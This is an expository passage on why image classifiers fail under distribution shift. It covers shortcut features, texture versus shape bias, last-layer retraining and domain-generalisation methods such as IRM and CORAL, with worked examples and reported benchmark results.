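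A model with two features and invented numbers is enough to show why this happens. The label $y$ is $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels, which are equally common. The core feature $x$ is normally distributed with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, so its sign usually matches $y$, but not always. The shortcut $s$ has no noise. It is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and equals $y$ in 95% of training cases. At test time, $s$ is unrelated to $y$.

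A classifier that uses only the core feature answers "cow" when $x$ is positive. It is right with probability $\Phi(1)$, about 84%, on both training and test data. The best classifier for the training data combines both pieces of evidence. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "cow" there are

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1 \mid x,s)}{P(y=-1 \mid x,s)} = 2x + s\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2x + 2.94\,s$$

so this classifier answers "cow" when $x + 1.47\,s$ is positive. On grass, an animal passes as a cow unless $x$ is below $-1.47$. On sand, it needs an $x$ above $1.47$. A real cow meets the first condition 99.3% of the time and the second only 31.8% of the time, and by symmetry the same figures hold for camels. The accuracies are therefore

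$$\text{training: } 0.95 \times 0.993 + 0.05 \times 0.318 \approx 0.96$$

$$\text{test: } 0.5 \times 0.993 + 0.5 \times 0.318 \approx 0.66$$

| Classifier | Training data | Shortcut unrelated to label | Shortcut reversed (wrong in 95% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Shortcut only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Best for the training data | 96% | 66% | 35% |

More data does not remove the problem. The 96% classifier is the best possible one for the training distribution, and a larger sample only brings the trained classifier closer to it. Testing on a held-out part of the data doesn't reveal the problem either, because the 96% classifier beats the core-only one there by 12 points. To notice it, an engineer would have to know beforehand that grass is unreliable, or have data in which the relation between grass and the label varies.

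What does help is a better core feature. Halve its noise, to a standard deviation of 0.5, and leave everything else as it was. The core feature alone now gives 97.7%, and the best classifier for the training data gets 99.2% in training and 94.7% after the shift. It still puts some weight on the shortcut, but the shift costs it less than 5 points instead of 30. In this model, then, a backbone with sharper core features makes a classifier more robust even if nobody changes how the classifier is trained. That is one respectable reason to expect pretraining to matter. (The calculation assumes training on labels. Contrastive training on captioned images, which a later section takes up, can weigh the two features differently.)

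The model also shows roughly how loose Ben-David and colleagues' bound is. For linear classifiers on these two features, with the original noise, the source error is 4.0%, half the divergence is 30.7% and $\lambda$ is 26.7%. The bound on the error after the shift is their sum, 61.4%. The actual error is 34%, and random guessing would give 50%.

### What gradient training adds

The core feature in this model may be too weak, since people can recognise a cow from its shape without looking at the ground. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) makes essentially this objection to earlier theory. If the core feature predicts the label only partly, a classifier that maximises accuracy cannot ignore the shortcut, but networks also rely on shortcuts in tasks where the shape settles the label completely. The two-feature model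 still applies to those tasks if the backbone's version of the shape is noisy, which it may be even when the shape is clear to a person. However, several results suggest that gradient training, the gradual adjustment of weights to reduce the loss, adds a preference of its own.

One such preference is simplicity bias. If a shortcut and a core feature both predict the label perfectly but the shortcut is simpler to compute, a network trained by gradient descent tends to use the shortcut. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of handwritten digits to small photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks relied on the digits, the simpler half. Swapping the photographs at random hardly affected their accuracy, while swapping the digits reduced it to chance.

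Nagarajan and colleagues looked for failures in still easier tasks, where the core features are fully predictive, a linear classifier can use them, and the shortcut is sometimes wrong. One task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with an extra number standing in for background colour. They varied how often this number agreed with the label in training and made it always disagree at test time. The more often it agreed in training, the lower the test accuracy, even though the digits alone were enough to separate the classes. They attribute such failures to two kinds of imbalance in the data, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

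Geometric skew concerns the max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes for weights of a given size. Gradient training of a linear classifier approaches it as training continues indefinitely. Separating many varied pictures by their core features takes larger weights than separating a few. If the classifier puts some weight on the background, this separates most cows and camels, and only the few animals on an unusual background have to be separated by core features alone. The total size of the weights is then smaller, so the max-margin classifier uses the background even though the core features would be enough to separate the classes.

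Statistical skew comes from stopping after a finite time, as all real training does. The simplest case can be solved exactly. Let the core feature equal $y$ with no noise at all, let the shortcut equal $y$ in 95% of cases as before, and let the classifier add them up with weights $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero. With an exponential loss, the quantity that training reduces is

$$0.95\,e^{-(a+b)} + 0.05\,e^{-(a-b)}$$

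In the limit of small steps, the weights after training time $t$ (the number of steps times the step size) satisfy

$$a+b = \ln(1+1.9\,t), \qquad a-b = \ln(1+0.1\,t)$$

At first, the shortcut's weight grows 90% as fast as the core feature's. Later it levels off at about 1.47, while the core weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of time. The ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight, $b/a$, is 0.62 at $t=10$, 0.37 at $t=100$, 0.24 at $t=1{,}000$ and still 0.11 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The max-margin classifier for this data ignores the shortcut, but gradient training approaches it very slowly. At $t=100$, the model still labels a half-hidden cow on sand "camel" when the cow's core feature has fallen from 1 to 0.3.

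Nagarajan and colleagues also prove a converse, that these linear classifiers do not rely on the shortcut in easy tasks with neither skew. The proof covers only linear classifiers under strict conditions, and the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

Enlarging a network can reduce its accuracy on rare groups, such as waterbirds pictured on land. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) enlarged models past the size at which they fit every training example. Average accuracy kept improving, but accuracy on rare groups fell, even though the training gave those groups extra weight. The researchers suggest that a large model can apply the shortcut to the majority and memorise the exceptions, which is easier than learning the core feature.

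The reweighting remedy described earlier, in which each beach cow counts 25 times, has little effect once a network fits every training picture. The loss on the beach cows is then close to zero, and multiplying it by 25 still leaves it close to zero. Zhai also says that heuristic methods such as reweighting usually don't work as expected under distribution shift.

Sometimes the data does not determine which features a network will use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They repeatedly trained the same kind of network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test set but differed much more on some of the blurred and distorted images in ImageNet-C. An engineer could not use the ordinary test score to choose between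 them.

Underspecification is compatible with the linear trends in the previous section, where ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly, because the two findings mostly concern different shifts. Models with the same ordinary accuracy perform similarly on ImageNetV2, but their accuracy can vary widely on the hospital slides of Camelyon17.

### Texture against shape

None of this establishes which shortcuts image networks use. The most influential answer has been that they rely on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images in which texture and shape conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet, have layers that slide small filters across the picture.

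A style-transfer program, which repaints one picture in the style of another, combined 160 pictures of objects on a white background with 48 pictures of textures to make 1,280 conflict images. The original pictures covered 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck, and all four networks in the study classified every one correctly. Ten people saw each conflict image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

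When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. This percentage became known as shape bias.

Geirhos and colleagues blamed the training data rather than the design of the networks. One clue was that networks hardly need shape to classify ImageNet pictures. BagNets can only use small patches of a picture, and the most restricted version used patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which can show fur but are too small to show an animal. It still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures.

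To remove the shortcut, they repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which left the shapes largely intact but made the textures useless as a guide to the class. On this new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the same BagNet had an accuracy of only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after training on ordinary ImageNet, and was more robust to most kinds of noise and distortion, though not to blur. However, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both datasets together, then briefly on ordinary ImageNet alone, brought accuracy back up to 76.7%.

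In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) also found that CNNs have no particular difficulty with shape. They used large letters made of small copies of another letter, a stimulus from 1970s psychology in which "shape" and "texture" differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

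Hermann and colleagues traced much of the bias towards texture to how engineers prepare the training pictures. They usually train on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a picture and so often cut off the object's outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Also distorting the colours, blurring, adding noise, using larger crops and training for longer raised it to 62.2%, without using any paintings. The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 40.4% for ordinary training on labels with the same distortions.

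### Backgrounds and architecture

Evidence suggests that networks rely on backgrounds as well as textures, as in the example of the cow on the beach. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Networks could often identify the class from the background alone. With the most misleading background for each object, they misclassified up to about 88% of pictures, even though they could classify the object correctly on its own. More accurate networks depended less on backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues also mention that CNNs are far better than people at classifying ImageNet pictures with the object removed.

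Backgrounds can be useful evidence, since fish are usually in water. The pasted pictures measure how much a network depends on such regularities, but the harm depends on how often the regularities fail to hold. Models trained on captions can also depend on backgrounds, as the CounterAnimal dataset, discussed later, shows for CLIP.

A different architecture may help. Vision Transformers (ViTs) cut a picture into patches and compare every patch with every other, so even their early layers can combine distant parts of an object. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared ViTs with CNNs of similar or larger size and found the ViTs more than 5 points more accurate under most kinds of shift. The ViTs also lost less accuracy when objects were pasted onto a random background instead of another background from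 the same class. Giving a CNN the ViTs' more varied training pictures raised its accuracy on the pasted images but made this loss larger, so the ViTs' weaker dependence on background seems to come from the architecture.

The advantage of ViTs is less clear for other shifts. When models were trained on photographs from the DomainNet benchmark and tested on its sketches, VGG-16, an older CNN, scored 27.8%, a ResNet-50-style network 32.6% and a small ViT 39.3%. Most of the ViTs were also more accurate than the CNNs on the renditions of ImageNet-R, but their accuracy fell about as much as the CNNs' did relative to ordinary pictures of the same classes. Judged by effective robustness, much of the ViTs' advantage may just be higher overall accuracy.

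In a more tightly controlled comparison, Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with a local form of attention, the operation that ViTs use to compare patches, and trained both versions with the same settings. Shape bias was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% with convolution. At least on this measure, architecture makes some difference, but far less than the choice of training pictures.

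### Objections to the texture account

The conflict experiment has drawn a lot of criticism, some of it hard to answer. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the repainting spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. The "textures" also contain pieces of outline and colour, and the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. More fundamentally, a network might follow texture when the two cues conflict but not need it to recognise a normal picture.

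Burgert and colleagues weakened or removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to weaken texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written class names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

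| | Shuffled, 3×3 grid | Shuffled, 6×6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that older CNNs depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts, rather than on texture. They think reliance on local shape may have been mistaken for reliance on texture in the conflict experiment. Better training removes much of this dependence without changing the architecture, and CLIP behaves most like people.

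Comparisons between columns need care, though, because smoothing is the milder treatment. Burgert and colleagues found that, on ImageNet pictures, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network would have to depend very heavily on texture to lose as much from smoothing as from shuffling. Shuffling also creates sharp artificial edges, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons down a column are safer. When the texture is smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 loses about ten times as much as people do (20% against 2%). This is compatible with an unusual dependence on texture, but not with the strong claim that texture is nearly all these networks use.

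Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the conflict images and found many of them unrecognisable. When 88 people tried to name the cues, agreement on the textures was poor, at 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. CNNs choosing freely among all the ImageNet classes got the shape right in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that many images were hard for both people and networks, but shape bias excludes all answers that match neither cue. It is also a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

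Kim and colleagues built a cleaner test from 6,000 pictures. It shows shapes and textures in separate images and uses classes that people can recognise from shape or texture alone. They score a network by how high the right class ranks among all its guesses. ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49 on this test, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the earlier one. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and DINOv2 both show a preference for shape. DINOv2 was trained on pictures without captions, so language can't be the only way to produce that preference.

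The new test measures how well a network can use each cue when the other is absent, so the cues no longer conflict. Kim and colleagues regard this as a better-founded measure of preference, but a network could use both cues equally well and still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Such conflicts are the relevant case for the two-feature problem above.

It is also doubtful how much shape bias explains accuracy on shifted images. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, colour distortion alone raised shape bias from 19.5% to 25.8% and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 22.4% to 28.1%. The remaining changes raised shape bias to 62.2% but added only another 2.4 points of accuracy on the sketches. If shape bias were what made networks accurate on sketches, these changes should have helped much more than colour distortion did. Burgert and colleagues cite other work in which training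 on repainted images improved robustness independently of shape bias.

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task and on what changes between training and test. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images depended on texture much more than networks trained on everyday photographs, and that networks for medical images depended more on colour. For classifying land use, texture is arguably a core feature rather than a shortcut, because a ploughed field has no characteristic outline.

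I think the evidence supports a narrower claim than the original slogan, which is that older CNNs with basic training depend on small-scale detail more than people do, and that this is due more to the training pictures than to the architecture. The networks also retained some information about larger shapes. Hermann and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to read the shape category of conflict images from its last convolutional layer. The classifier was right 66.2% of the time, against about 6% by chance, although the network's own answers mostly followed the texture. The classifier had the advantage of training on conflict images, and it was less accurate on the averaged features that the network's final layer receives. Even so, the network didn't use some of the information it had for a better answer, which is why several later studies retrained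 only the last layer.

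## Whether the features are missing or the classifier misuses them

When a network labels a cow on a beach "camel", its backbone may never have learned a feature for the shape of a cow, or it may compute that feature but the linear classifier on top gives more weight to the colour of the ground. Fixing a missing feature requires a better backbone, perhaps with different pretraining, while fixing the weighting only requires training a new last layer, which takes minutes.

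### Retraining only the last layer

To tell the two faults apart, researchers freeze the backbone and train a new linear classifier on images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If accuracy recovers, the backbone had already learned the core feature.

In the two-feature model from the previous section, the best classifier for the training data was right only 66% of the time once ground colour stopped predicting the animal. Suppose we retrain the classifier on data where ground colour is unrelated to the label. If the backbone supplies both the shape $x$ and the ground colour $s$, the new classifier gives $s$ no weight, and accuracy rises to 84%, the most that $x$ allows. If the backbone supplies only $s$, accuracy is 50%. If it has already merged the two into a single number, $x + 1.47\,s$, the best new classifier reaches about 68%. The merged number still carries information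 about shape, but a linear classifier can't separate it from the ground colour, so a failure to recover accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the backbone learned nothing about shape.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) applied this test to Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, and the rarest of the four combinations of bird and background has only 56 pictures. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination the model classifies least accurately.

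A ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with ERM, had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. Replacing its last layer with one trained on held-out pictures, with equal numbers from each group, raised this to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training picture, reached 91.4% on the worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men make up 1% of the data, the new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a follow-up study by Izmailov and others that found features from ordinary training were about as good as features from methods designed to resist shortcuts.

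One test of the diagnosis replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on data where the background always matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the usual test pictures. On grey backgrounds it reached 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds.

All these backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may already have had good features for birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pairs of pictures, much like the digits joined to cars and trucks in the previous section. When the simple upper picture always predicted the label, the networks misclassified every mismatched pair in the worst group. A new linear classifier could still recover the lower picture's class with high accuracy if that picture was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the upper picture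 predicted the label in only 99% or 95% of cases, the classifier could recover cars and trucks too. So features can go missing, but in these experiments that happened only when the shortcut was much simpler than the lower picture and always predicted the label.

### What data the new layer needs

The recovery on Waterbirds depends on the retraining data. The new layer trains on equal numbers of pictures from all four groups, which requires background labels. The test pictures come from the same four groups, so this is subpopulation shift. The result shows that a good classifier exists for the frozen features, but not that anyone could find it without such data, or that it would work in a domain missing from the retraining set.

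Retraining the last layer helped less with unfamiliar styles on ImageNet. Retraining a ResNet-50's last layer on pictures with shuffled backgrounds made it less dependent on backgrounds but improved accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R only slightly. Retraining it on ordinary pictures together with Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted version, raised ImageNet-R accuracy from 23.8% to 27.2%. (These figures are lower than the 36.1% given earlier, probably because all 1,000 classes were allowed as answers.) Training the whole network on the same mixture gave 27.6%, so retraining the last layer alone was enough to get most of the improvement, though the improvement was small.

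The last layer mattered less for shape bias. Retraining only that layer on repainted pictures raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81% from training the whole network on them. Some shape information may be lost just before the last layer, where a CNN averages its features over the picture. Hermann and colleagues found shape harder to decode after that step. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) proposes changing how a trained CNN combines its features at that step, to separate core features from shortcuts.

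Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran a version of the test on new domains. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on all but one domain of a benchmark and froze it. Then they trained a new linear classifier on labelled pictures from every domain, including the one left out. They call this "cheating", although they tested the classifier's accuracy on other pictures from the left-out domain.

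Accuracy rose by roughly 10 to 15 points over the best existing methods. It usually came close to that of a network trained end to end on all the domains, though the gap was about 5 points on a few of them. The same cheating did not reliably work on pretrained features without the fine-tuning, so having thousands of features to choose from doesn't fully explain the result. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM may already learn good enough features, and that the difficulty is finding a robust classifier for them.

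Their test is easier to pass than the one on Waterbirds, because the last layer trains on labelled examples from the domain it is tested on. Suppose one feature separates cows from camels in photographs and is zero for every drawing, while another separates them in drawings and is noise in photographs. A classifier trained on both styles can add the two features and succeed on both. Training on photographs alone would not teach a classifier to use the second feature. A backbone with these two features would therefore pass the cheating test even though neither feature identifies the animal in both styles. Rosenfeld and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that features can be sufficient without corresponding to anything semantically meaningful.

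### Looking for features that are stable across domains

Without labels from the test domain, an engineer has to work out from the training domains alone which features to trust. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for this purpose. It looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training domain. With $R^e$ for the expected loss in domain $e$, the objective is

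$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

If cows stand on grass more often in one country than in another, the best weight for grass differs between the two countries, so grass violates the constraint.

A numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues makes this concrete. The task is to predict $Y$ from one of its causes, $X_1$, and one of its effects, $X_2$:

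$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

Let $\sigma^2$ be 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The best linear predictor that uses both inputs gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.09 in the first domain and 0.05 in the second, and puts the remaining weight on $X_2$. If the predictor uses only $X_1$, the best weight is 1 in both domains. ERM relies mainly on $X_2$ because it is the less noisy guide to $Y$, and makes very large errors if the way $X_2$ is generated later changes. IRM uses $X_1$ instead, because its best weight is the same in both domains.

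Solving the constrained problem exactly is impractical for a deep network, because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w \cdot \phi) \big|_{w=1} \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the whole network and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. If the output is well scaled for a domain, a tiny change in $w$ does not alter the loss there, and the penalty for that domain is zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight stability gets relative to accuracy.

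CORAL, short for correlation alignment, asks for a different kind of stability. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) describes it as a way to match the second-order statistics of a source and a target domain without target labels, and *Deep CORAL* (2016) built it into the training of deep networks. In domain generalisation, it compares the training domains with each other. For each pair $a$ and $b$, with feature means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $C$, the penalty is, apart from scaling,

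$$\|\mu_a - \mu_b\|^2 + \|C_a - C_b\|_F^2$$

where the last term adds up the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices. CORAL ignores the labels in this comparison. Arjovsky and colleagues object that a core feature may really have different distributions in different domains. In their example, $X_1$ varies more in the second domain, so a method that insists on equal distributions would reject it.

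Rosenfeld and colleagues prefer to keep the backbone unchanged and adjust its features afterwards. Their method, DARE, rescales each domain's features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance (whitening), then trains one linear classifier on the result. The classifier must also give every class the same probability at each domain's average feature vector, so that a shift in the average does not favour any class. For the unseen domain, DARE uses the average of the training domains' rescalings. On the same fine-tuned features, it performed as well as or better than earlier methods. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) also recommends whitening to counter shortcuts.

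### DomainBed

Many papers reported that methods of this kind beat ERM, but they used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed, DomainBed, to compare the methods under equal conditions. Its first version had nine algorithms and seven datasets, two of them artificial variants of the MNIST digits. For the other five, they used each algorithm to fine-tune an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on all domains but one, then tested it on the remaining domain.

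Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings of each algorithm for each test domain. They chose among these in three ways: by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, by accuracy on training domains left out in turn, or, purely as a diagnostic, by accuracy on the test domain itself. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, when they chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.

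| Dataset | Domains | Pictures | Classes | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 65 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 68.6 |
| Terra Incognita | Four camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 46.4 |
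| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.8 |

Across the seven datasets, ERM averaged 67.0%, CORAL 67.2% and IRM 66.0%. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. ERM also beat the best published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison, including PACS, where the previous best was 84.5%. They suspect this is due to a larger network, stronger distortion of the training images and careful tuning, and say the same changes might improve other methods too.

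Results on Colored MNIST, one of the artificial datasets, depend heavily on how the settings are chosen. In the training domains, a digit's colour predicts its label better than its shape does, but the relation between colour and label reverses in the test domain. With settings chosen on the training domains, ERM scored 10.0% in the test domain and IRM 10.1%, which is what a network would score by following colour alone. With settings chosen on the test domain, ERM scored 30.0% and IRM 65.2%. IRM could find the stable feature, but accuracy on the training domains could not be used to identify which versions of the network had found it.

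These scores come from ImageNet-pretrained backbones; a later section covers DomainBed results with CLIP. Most of the algorithms change the backbone and the classifier together, so the scores can't show which part of the network causes the poor generalisation.

### Why the methods fail

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) separates failures of the features from failures of the classifier by splitting the error on unseen domains into four components. It compares the error rates of different linear classifiers on the same features. The increase from each row of the table to the next measures one kind of failure.

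| Error rate | Linear classifier | Measured on | What an increase over the row above means |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E_0$ | The network's own | Training domains | (Starting point: training pictures not learned) |
| $E_1$ | The best one for the unseen domains | Unseen domains | The features do not separate the classes there |
| $E_2$ | The best one for all domains together | Unseen domains | The features separate the classes, but differently in different domains |
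| $E_3$ | The network's own | Unseen domains | A shared classifier exists, but training did not find it |

The cheating test of Rosenfeld and colleagues corresponds to $E_2$.

Galstyan and colleagues found different failures on two datasets. The first was their own version of Colored MNIST, in which each domain assigns a random colour to each digit. Nearly all the algorithms had validation errors above 80%, yet $E_0$ and $E_1$ were close to zero. The features separated the digits in every domain, and the failure came from how the features aligned across domains and which classifier was learned. The algorithms had made the training domains indistinguishable from one another, but the new domain could still be told apart from them. One method, which directly penalises any statistical dependence between features and domain, reduced the error to 9% when its penalty was strong enough.

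On the hospital slides of Camelyon17, missing features were a larger part of the problem. For the algorithms that did well, the step from $E_0$ to $E_1$ was the largest component of the error at the validation hospital. Making the hospitals harder to tell apart did not help, and it had no correlation with accuracy. During training, the features became more alike across hospitals, even under plain ERM, while their ability to separate tumours at the unseen hospitals became unstable.

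Galstyan and colleagues then took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with BYOL, a method that learns from unlabelled images, froze it, and trained only the last layer, using data from the training hospitals alone. The error at the test hospital was 7.0%, against 28.7% for a network trained from scratch with ERM. On the frozen features, IRM did no better than ERM (8.1% error against 7.7% with the same regularisation). The two backbones differed in architecture as well as training, so pretraining may not explain the whole improvement. Galstyan and colleagues also say that the causal link between poor features and similarity across domains is unclear. Still, this is a harder and more practical test than Rosenfeld and colleagues', because the last layer was trained without data from the test hospital.

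Penalties such as IRM's also make training difficult. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) tested nine methods on the original Colored MNIST. All nine failed when training started from random weights. They did better when trained with ERM first, but doing this for too long could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. Six also drifted away from the correct solution when training started there, even with the largest penalty in the search range. One possible reason, for which the paper cites *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), is that unwanted solutions also satisfy the constraints.

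### The case that ordinary training learns too few features

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou therefore tried to give the network a wider choice of features before applying any penalty. Their procedure, Bonsai, first trains a network normally and sorts the training pictures into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong. It then trains a second network to do well on both groups, which is impossible with the first network's features alone. Finally, it trains a single network to reproduce the outputs of the first two, so its backbone has to contain the features of both.

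On Camelyon17, ERM with a frozen Bonsai backbone reached 78.2% at the test hospital, compared with 66.6% for ordinary ERM, and results varied much less between runs. A third round of the Bonsai procedure lowered accuracy to 72.9%, because it added weaker features to a backbone of fixed size. On Colored MNIST, ERM relied on the wrong feature even though the frozen Bonsai backbone also provided a better one. It scored only 35.6%, while IRM on the same features scored 69.9%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained without colour.

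Rosenfeld and colleagues' claim concerns classifiers that also train on the target domain. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou present the Camelyon17 result as evidence against it, since new classifiers on frozen ERM features reached only about 70%. But these classifiers trained only on the original hospitals, so both papers could be right. The high $E_1$ that Galstyan and colleagues measured is stronger evidence that ERM's features are inadequate on this dataset.

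Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, give a more general argument. Let $C_P(\Phi)$ be the lowest expected loss that a linear classifier can reach on distribution $P$ with the set of features $\Phi$. A second set $\Phi'$ adds something useful only if

$$C_P(\Phi \cup \Phi') < C_P(\Phi)$$

If $\Phi$ is the best possible feature set for the training distribution, adding other features cannot lower the loss there, so training does not favour keeping them. On a new distribution $Q$, these features may lower the loss a great deal. A network that recognises cows perfectly from their heads gains nothing in training from a feature for hooves, but would need one for pictures where the head is hidden.

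To test this, they trained several ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and joined the networks' features into one vector. They then trained linear classifiers on this vector for other tasks, including species recognition on iNaturalist. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Backbone | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
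| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained as one network | 94 million | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 million | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 million | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

The wide network and the ten separate ones are about equally accurate on ImageNet but differ by 11 points on iNaturalist, so size alone does not explain the gain. When four networks are trained as one, the combined model comes to rely almost entirely on one member, and training does little to make the others learn features of their own.

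Two smaller experiments suggest that training discards features as well as failing to find them. Weight decay, a common and mild penalty on large weights, raised a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%. But the accuracy of a linear classifier for CIFAR-100 on the same network's features fell from 49.7% to 29.2%. In the other experiment, Zhang and Bottou joined the features of five snapshots from a single training run. On tasks with few examples per class, this worked about as well as joining the features of five separate networks and much better than the best single snapshot, so the run had evidently found useful features and later dropped them.

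Most of these tests measure transfer to new tasks, with labelled examples for training the last layer, so they do not directly measure robustness in an unseen domain. The Camelyon17 test comes closer, because the networks and the last layer were trained on the original hospitals and tested on a new one. Joining the features of 20 networks raised accuracy at the new hospital from 66.6% to 76.5%. Joining features also helped when the networks were pretrained on a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures, so more varied pretraining data did not remove the effect.

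### What this implies about older backbones

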